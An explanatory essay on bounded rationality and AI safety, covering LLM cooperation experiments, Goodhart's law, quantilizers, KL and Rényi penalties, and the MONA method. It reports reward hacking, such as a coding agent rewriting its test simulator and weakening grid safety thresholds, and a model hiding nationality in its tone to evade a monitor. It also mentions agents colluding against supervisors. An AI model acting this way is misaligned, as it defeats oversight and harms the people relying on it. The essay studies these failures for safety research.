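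The result depends on how the players measure a gain. If they average it over the remaining rounds instead of the whole game, they defect in the last round, where defecting gains a full point. In the round before, defecting gains 1 point over two rounds, or 0.5 a round, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round until the point where 100 rounds remain and the gain is only 0.01 a round, small enough for them to ignore. In a 1,000-round game, they can therefore cooperate for 901 rounds before defecting for the last 99, but in a 100-round game they can cooperate only in the first round. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, proves a more favourable result for a class of "smooth" games, in which a very small tolerance supports full cooperation until very near the end.

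*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) shows that doubt about the partner can have a similar effect even if both players are perfectly rational. A player who thinks the other might be a simple machine that cooperates until betrayed benefits from cooperating and defecting only near the end. A perfectly rational partner then has a reason to act like such a machine.

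This cooperation may harm outsiders. The players in Radner's model were competing firms, which cooperated by holding back output to keep prices high. Limits on reasoning that help AI agents cooperate could similarly help them collude against their customers or the people supervising them.

### Committing before thinking

Limited reasoning is more dangerous when an agent can gain by making a binding threat before anyone else does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can happen between agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents don't care whether someone's past malice created their current options, so they give in to a threat if that is the best option left, which rewards whoever commits first.

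Suppose two agents have 10 points to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. If neither makes a binding demand, they take 5 each. If one binds itself to demand 8 and the other finds out, the other's best option is to accept 2. If both bind themselves to demand 8, they get nothing.

If the partner makes a binding demand with probability p, making one too is worth 8(1 − p) points and waiting is worth 2p + 5(1 − p). Demanding is better when p is below 0.6. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each makes the demand 60% of the time. Both therefore make it, and get nothing, in 36% of cases. They average 3.2 points each, compared with 5 if both had waited.

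Perfectly rational agents could commit too early, but limited computation makes this problem worse because thinking takes time. While an agent is working out what its partner will do, the partner may bind itself, so each has a reason to commit before thinking the matter through. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo warns that such early commitments can be disastrous, and that building advanced AI and letting it modify itself may create these conditions. Kokotajlo describes these claims as vaguely stated and weakly held.

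Threats can also fail because an agent misjudges its target. A perfectly rational target that cares only about points always accepts 2 points over nothing. A target that follows Boltzmann choice accepts 88% of the time at temperature 1, but only 60% of the time at temperature 5. Against the noisier target, demanding 8 earns about 4.8 points on average, slightly less than an equal split. An agent that knows this won't make the demand, so the target's erratic behaviour protects it. An agent that expects a rational target makes the demand anyway, and both get nothing 40% of the time.

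One remedy is for agents to refuse unfair offers even when refusing leaves them worse off. If an agent is known to reject anything below 4, nobody gains by demanding 8. But this policy is itself a commitment, and it deters a threat only if the other agent learns of it in time. It might also help if demands became binding only after a delay. Two agents that had both demanded 8 could then see the clash and withdraw, though each might hold out for the other to withdraw first. More intelligent agents would find these solutions more easily, but they would have to do so before committing.

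### Programs that read each other's code

Commitments can help agents cooperate if the agents can inspect each other. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If each program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, they will cooperate when their code is identical, but a trivial difference would make both defect.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a more robust approach, in which a program searches for a proof that its partner will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two such programs can cooperate even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

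Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, solves this problem. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, the system can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

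Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch proves a version for programs with limited resources and shows that they can still cooperate if they can search far enough. The two programs don't need the same code, and a program that always defects can't exploit them, because no valid proof will show that it cooperates.

This method would be hard to apply to language models, because proving how a model with billions of parameters will behave is much harder than analysing a short program. Similarity between agents may be a rough substitute for proof. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them before a prisoner's dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0% similarity, cooperated more as similarity rose, and always cooperated at 100%. Higher reasoning effort brought the models' behaviour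 closer to the formal theory of similarity-based cooperation. With more than two players, this kind of cooperation became very difficult.

### Experiments on models that reason

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether explicit reasoning changes how models treat other players. In its public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and choose whether to keep them or put them into a common pool. The experimenters double the pool and divide it equally, so each contributed point returns half a point to its contributor, although the group gains overall.

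In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. The rate fell by about 60% when the model first worked through five or six reasoning steps, and it was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its answer and respond again had a similar effect.

They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in several games, including a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

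| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The o1 model was also less willing than GPT-4o to spend points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player, doing so in 59% of trials compared with 98%. When groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

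*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. Before contributing, each player chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 contributed by people in the original human experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and its players gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases.

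Within one reasoning model, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0, perhaps because its ratio of punishments to rewards also rose. At high effort, the players earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had with no contributions or sanctions. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that larger contributions don't always leave a group better off.

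### What later experiments changed

Most of these comparisons involve different models, which may differ in training as well as how much they reason. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, some with thinking both on and off, on 38 games. Across ten games that measured cooperation, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, at 36.6% to 31.0%.

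Differences between companies and generations were much larger. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3, but fell across OpenAI's smallest models, from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning ability, size or generation did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally become less cooperative as their reasoning improves.

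*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found no general decline in cooperation between two generations of models. The models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Three older models without built-in reasoning cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time, and three newer reasoning models between 52% and 57%. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners but only 18% with exploitative ones.

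De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more points whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they were trying to match a partner's defection. The reasoning models cooperated every time. Even with smaller thinking budgets, the reasoning models did better than the older ones, which suggests that training accounts for at least part of the improvement.

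More memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven openly available models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds, but in only 21% when it could see the last 80.

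The cause is different from the one in Neyman's theorem. These games continued after each round with probability 0.99, so the players had no known last round to exploit. Instead, a single defection could lead to a long series of retaliations that stayed in the models' memory. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long record of cooperation, the models cooperated substantially more. Removing explicit reasoning often reduced the decline too. But training Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points when its memory was longest, so the effect of reasoning depended on its content.

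### Is longer reasoning more rational?

Whether defection is rational depends on the player's goal. Li and Shirado's prompts described the rules and payoffs but didn't tell the models to maximise their own points. In their public goods game, contributing would be rational for a model whose goal was to maximise the group's total. In one trial, GPT-4o wrote itself reasoning steps that ended with an instruction to ensure self-interest. By reasoning at greater length, the model had added a goal that wasn't in the prompt, which is different from pursuing a given goal more effectively.

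How well a strategy does also depends on the partner. In Affonso's basic prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting on a cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, a program that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, always defecting earns 14 points over ten rounds. Always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating until a defection in the last round earns 32. An agent that applies backward induction to every partner would always defect, and so would do badly against tit-for-tat, even though its reasoning would be correct for a perfectly rational opponent.

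Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour was close to the 32-point strategy. In the ten-round cooperation games, it cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, giving up a small gain, as Radner's players do. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, because its written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even at the end, though it may instead not be applying backward induction to these choices.

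Longer reasoning can even lead a model away from a task's goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents with a shared objective could help one another without losing anything themselves, but some capable models withheld help. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market. GPT-4.1-mini almost never withheld help deliberately, but it also did badly because it wasn't competent enough at the task.

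## Can an agent be made safer by having it optimise less?

Limiting how hard an agent optimises can make it safer. The best-understood limits keep the agent's behaviour close to that of a trusted source, such as a person or an earlier model, so they make the agent only as safe as that source. They also reduce performance, and limiting each part of a system may not limit the system as a whole.

### Why maximising a proxy is risky

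Most AI systems optimise a proxy, because nobody can write down everything they want. According to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and a company that judges its support desk by customer ratings could experience all four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If quality and luck contribute equally to ratings, and both follow normal distributions, replies rated 4 points above the mean are, on average, only 2 points above the mean in quality. Causal Goodhart comes from acting on something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. Customers with simple problems may write short messages and also leave satisfied, but capping the length of messages won't make customers more satisfied. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the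 proxy tracked the goal. Among ordinary replies, helpful ones get the best ratings, but the best-rated of all possible replies may promise every customer a full refund. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. If the company pays its staff according to their ratings, some will offer customers vouchers in exchange for five stars.

Noise of this kind is a weak reason to optimise less, since a higher-rated reply is still better on average. The extremal and adversarial forms are more worrying because, under them, a strong optimiser can do worse than a weak one.

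*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it would do little harm. A very capable agent could reduce power cuts by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and pass the tests by rewriting the simulator. The grid would then be at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

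They also prove a lower bound on how much designers must communicate to prevent such outcomes. In the simplest version, each outcome is safe with probability s and attainable with probability a. The agent knows which outcomes are attainable and brings about the one its proxy ranks highest. For that outcome to be safe with probability v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

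bits of information about what the designers want. The factor 1/a appears because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so they have to cover many.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe and one in a million is attainable, a proxy that is safe half the time needs about 4 million bits of information. Designers could easily supply that half a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitive, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designers might have to cover millions or billions of them. Their bound also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. They extend it to agents that generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but human preferences probably have more structure than that. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a capable optimiser could cause a catastrophe more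 strongly than the claim that it would.

The same model gives a reason to limit optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it gently enough. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees only that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of optimisation exist. Designers would still have to find them.

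### Satisficers

A satisficer can still choose a dangerous action, even though satisficing seems the obvious way to optimise gently. Suppose a trading agent will accept any action with an expected profit of at least $5,000. It could buy an index fund, research individual shares, or trigger a market crash and profit from the fall. All three meet the standard, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which it will choose. That depends on the order in which it considers them, just as the result for Simon's house seller, who took the first acceptable offer, depended on which acceptable buyer came first. A trading agent that starts with what human traders usually do will probably settle on something ordinary, but one that searches in a different order might not.

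Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that becoming a maximiser may be an acceptable option for a satisficer. A maximiser would earn at least $5,000, so a satisficer that rewrites itself as one, or builds one, also meets the standard. The standard doesn't require this, but it doesn't rule it out either, and writing a simple instruction to maximise profit may take less effort than working out a good trade.

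Capping the utility function at $5,000 doesn't solve the problem, because the agent is still a maximiser and will try to make reaching the cap as certain as possible. If an index fund has a 95% chance of earning $5,000 and rigging the market has a 99.9% chance, the agent will rig the market.

### Quantilizers

The researcher Jessica Taylor designed quantilizers to settle the choice that satisficing leaves open. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes them as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A quantilizer needs a proxy utility function and a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source would take each action. It then follows three steps:

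1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q, counting only part of the last one if necessary.
3. Choose among the kept actions at random, in proportion to the base probabilities kept.

The table applies this to the trading agent, with a human trader as the trusted source.

| Action | Expected profit | Trader | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Quantilizer, q = 1% | Maximiser |
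|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | $1,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | $5,000 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research shares | $8,000 | 9.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Trigger a crash | $1 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |

The trader would trigger a crash once in a million decisions. With q at 1%, the quantilizer does so once in 10,000.

The general guarantee has a short proof. Let b(a) be the base probability of action a, and p(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The third step divides the kept probabilities by q, so p(a) is never more than b(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that the proxy leaves out, and is never negative, then

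Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [b(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × Σ b(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted source's, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee. To meet the guarantee for every possible pattern of harm, a strategy can't choose any action a with probability above b(a)/q, where b(a) is the trusted source's probability of choosing a. A quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions that maximum probability.

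The guarantee is most useful when the source rarely causes the harms missing from the proxy. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this: people may forget to penalise some possible failures, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

Whether a quantilizer is worth using depends on how bad those rare harms are. In the trading example, the trader earns about $3,300 per decision on average, and the quantilizer with q at 1% earns about $8,100. But the quantilizer also causes 100 times as many crashes, so it improves on the trader only if a crash does less than about $48 million of damage. With q at 10%, it still earns about $8,000 and improves on the trader if a crash does less than about $520 million of damage. Most of the benefit here comes from mild optimisation, since lowering q from 10% to 1% adds only about $100 per decision and makes crashes ten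 times as common.

### Where the guarantee runs out

A guarantee that limits the risk of each decision can still allow a high risk over an agent's lifetime. If a quantilizer has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with each decision, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The trusted source's chance over the same number of decisions would be about 1%.

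Quantilization can give less protection when a plan has several steps and the quantilizer chooses each one separately. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and the source would take each one 1% of the time. The source would complete the sequence once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer that applied q = 1% at each step might complete it every time. If it ranked whole plans instead, with the same q, its chance would be at most one in 10,000. Whole plans are much harder to list and rank than single actions, but *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially, so the calculation need not be qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

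The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. Quantilizers, like satisficers, fall under Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about power-seeking, so the protection has to come from extreme actions being unlikely under the base distribution. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid Armstrong's problem because delegating to a maximiser would be a very unusual action under that distribution. That may be less true than it was in 2015, now that people routinely hand tasks to AI agents. If delegating to a powerful optimiser has a 1% probability under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q at 1% might do it every time.

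In practice, the base distribution would probably come from a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that a careful imitator has to remain uncertain about what a person would do in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions that a person would never take. If it puts the trader's chance of triggering a crash at one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the 1% quantilizer triggers one 10% of the time. The paper proposes using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

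### Staying close to a base model

AI companies have used a softer limit of the same kind to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's judgements to score answers, and the language model trains to earn high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the base model it started from. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) the base model's probability of giving it, and U(y) its score. Training then aims to maximise

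Σ π(y) U(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model. β is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the calculation uses a multiplier λ for that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

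U(y) − β [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + U(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials,

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(U(y)/β).

Each answer's base probability is multiplied by an exponential of its score. If the base model gave every answer the same probability, this would be Boltzmann choice with β as the temperature.

The bounded agent in Ortega and Braun's *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* adjusts its defaults by the same formula, since it too maximises expected utility minus a cost proportional to the KL divergence. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the inverse of the temperature as an exchange rate between information and utility. Formally, then, a language model fully optimised by this training is a bounded agent whose defaults are those of the base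 model.

The two theories interpret the penalty differently. Ortega and Braun's agent stays near its defaults because deliberation uses limited resources. They show, for example, that an agent that draws options at random and keeps the best one comes to follow a similar formula, with more draws corresponding to a lower temperature. A language model stays near its base model because its designers impose the penalty, and it may have plenty of computation to spare. The penalty limits how far the model departs from its base, which may itself be very capable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula differently from *Thermodynamics*, treating the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

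The KL penalty protects less well than a quantilizer when the proxy gives a harmful action an enormous score. For the trading agent, always triggering a crash has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, from the trader's behaviour. The agent triggers a crash about 2% of the time with β at $100,000, and 99.8% of the time with β at $50,000. Reducing the risk to one in 10,000 requires a β of about $217,000, and the agent then researches shares only 10.2% of the time, barely more often than the trader. The 1% quantilizer has the same risk of a crash but researches shares almost every time, because it ranks the actions and ignores how far apart their scores are.

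### When errors are heavy-tailed

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model.

Suppose the base model's reward exceeds any level t above 1 with probability 1/t³, which makes its average reward 1.5. A new policy behaves almost exactly like the base model, but raises the probability of a reward above some very high level t to 10/t. The table shows what happens as t increases. Its last column gives an alternative measure of divergence.

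| Level t | Base model's chance of exceeding t | New policy's chance | New average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 | 16.1 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 16.5 | 0.00003 | 20.7 |

The average reward stays eleven times as high as the base model's while the KL divergence shrinks almost to zero. If the extreme rewards are all due to error, the model's answers have hardly improved. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although they prove only that true quality stays near the base model's level. It could still lead to a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, depending on what the rare, high-scoring answers do.

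Switching to a satisficer doesn't necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues also consider one that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true quality back to what it would be with no threshold. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

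Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. The Starling 7B-alpha reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35. But they couldn't search all possible texts, and their results don't rule out heavy tails in future reward models. Light tails also aren't enough for safety, because real errors seem to depend on quality. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, true performance fell when models optimised a reward model too hard.

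Designers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but the cap may create a new error. A trading agent whose reward is capped in both directions has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both are past the lower cap.

Another option is a stricter penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which for order 2 is log Σ π(y)²/π₀(y). This penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does, even if the answer remains rare. In the table above, the Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 to 20.7 while the KL divergence falls. The paper proves that, for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how much the proxy reward can rise.

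They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a reward model whose scores they had raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to make the tails heavier. A stronger reward model, not used in training, judged the results. With the KL penalty, its scores rose at first and then collapsed, even as the training reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, its scores typically rose and then levelled off. The researchers created the heavy tails artificially, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about how often the problem occurs.

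Quantilizers are an extreme version of this approach. As its order increases, the Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y) over all answers y, and a quantilizer caps that ratio at 1/q.

Designers can also restrict the training process. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) limits the directions in which training can change a model, to reduce reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Tighter limits suppressed reward hacking more strongly but risked preventing the model from learning enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward. If people consistently prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, even weak optimisation will move a model towards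 flattery.

### Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that satisficers and quantilizers will be worth using, because they weaken an agent's planning and execution uniformly, including on tasks where strong optimisation would be harmless. It assesses more favourably the option of limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. This judgement is based on expected drawbacks, since most of the methods it discusses had not been tested in frontier systems.

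*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. It has no incentive to take a step whose only benefit is to make cheating possible later.

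Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then bad code that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

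In the second setting, the model had to rewrite each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

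In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The monitor may therefore have caused less of the concealment than it seemed to in the experiment.

In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode as soon as it detected a box entering the hole. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for a double reward, but the MONA agent didn't. When the overseer's judgements were very noisy, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary training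 in this setting.

MONA works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on actual results. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent rewrote loan applications and a fixed copy of the model then decided on them. When approval for the rewriting depended on the copy's decision, the agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that checks for the expected tests and returns memorised answers. The first problem occurs even if the overseer reports the results honestly, though both can look like failures of the overseer.

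MONA can also prevent an agent from discovering good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could usually detect and correct. They developed it for agents capable enough to cheat undetected.

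A shorter planning horizon isn't always safer. The assistant with limited goodwill from its user gambled less when it planned further ahead. MONA depends on the overseer for that foresight, so an overseer who ignored the risk of losing the user would recreate the problem.

### Strong optimisers from limited parts

These designs limit one agent at a time, so a system built from many limited agents may still optimise hard. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates this with a story about a language model that has no goals, keeps no memory between queries and cannot think for more than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

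In the story's worst case, running the program starts a chain of further queries. Some of the resulting programs detect that they are poorly coordinated and write better ones, until the whole collection works as a powerful optimiser. The model suggested the program because it answered the question well, without having this outcome as a goal.

The worst case requires many things to go right, and even in the story the program might simply crash. A simpler version of the problem requires much less. Suppose a program asks the 1% quantilizer from the trading example for 10,000 independent suggestions and carries out the one with the highest expected profit. The chance that any given suggestion is to trigger a market crash is one in 10,000, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is. If one is, the program chooses it. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds for each suggestion, but the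 program maximises expected profit when it chooses among them.

Designers can apply the limit to the whole system, for example by quantilizing over the actions it finally carries out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also discusses giving AI systems only well-defined tasks and a fixed set of resources, which would restrict what a program like the one in the story could do. Either measure works only if whoever assembles the system adopts it. In the story, the user reads the program, sees that it would run code nobody has checked, and decides not to run the program. Someone using an agent that runs its own code may never get the chance to read that code first.

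## Do approximately rational systems become more rational?

Some approximately rational systems will probably become more rational as they grow more capable, but no theorem shows that all of them must. If they all did, any protection or added harm from approximation would be temporary. The usual argument that systems will become more rational is that inconsistent agents lose money to others until they fail or repair themselves. Larger language models report more consistent preferences, although the order of the options still affects some of their choices.

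### Paying to go in circles

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying 1 penny each time. It ends with the apple it started with and 3 pence less. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader can repeat the trades until the agent runs out of money.

The trader can charge more if the agent's preferences are stronger. The table compares an agent with circular preferences to one that assigns each fruit a consistent value.

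| Swap | Most the cyclic agent will pay | Most the consistent agent will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Apple for banana | 4p | 4p |
| Banana for carrot | 3p | 3p |
| Carrot for apple | 2p | Nothing; it demands 7p |
| Full circle | 9p | 0p |

At these prices, the cyclic agent can pay for 11 circuits with £1. The consistent agent can't be exploited this way because, if the fruits are worth a, b and c to it, the three swaps are worth b − a, c − b and a − c, which always add up to zero.

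Omohundro argued in 2012 that losses like these make agents more rational over time. An irrational organism has weaknesses that its competitors can exploit, and natural selection gradually removes them, though weaknesses that nobody exploits can persist. Omohundro expected AI systems that can model and rewrite themselves to repair weaknesses before anyone exploited them. He called rational behaviour "a kind of attracting subspace" for self-improving systems, meaning that they tend to move towards it. The simpler designs on his ladder of architectures would then be stages that such a system passes through.

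Self-repair is harder than it sounds, though. The cyclic agent could end its losses by building a successor that prefers carrots to apples. But the successor would pay to turn an apple into a carrot, even though the original agent prefers the apple. Bales points out that the repair therefore has a drawback by the agent's own standards, at least if it cares what happens to the fruit and not who owns it. An agent that chooses imprecisely might also make itself worse, like the epsilon-optimizers whose small errors could grow with each rewrite.

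### Is there a theorem?

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or risk losing something it values for no gain. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems they cite shows this.

Only agents that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility, but their theorem doesn't show that other agents will lose anything. Dutch book arguments do involve sets of bets that lose whatever happens, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none. However, it assumes that the agent can rank all its options.

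Thornley attacks that assumption, which is called completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes it prefer that pot. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

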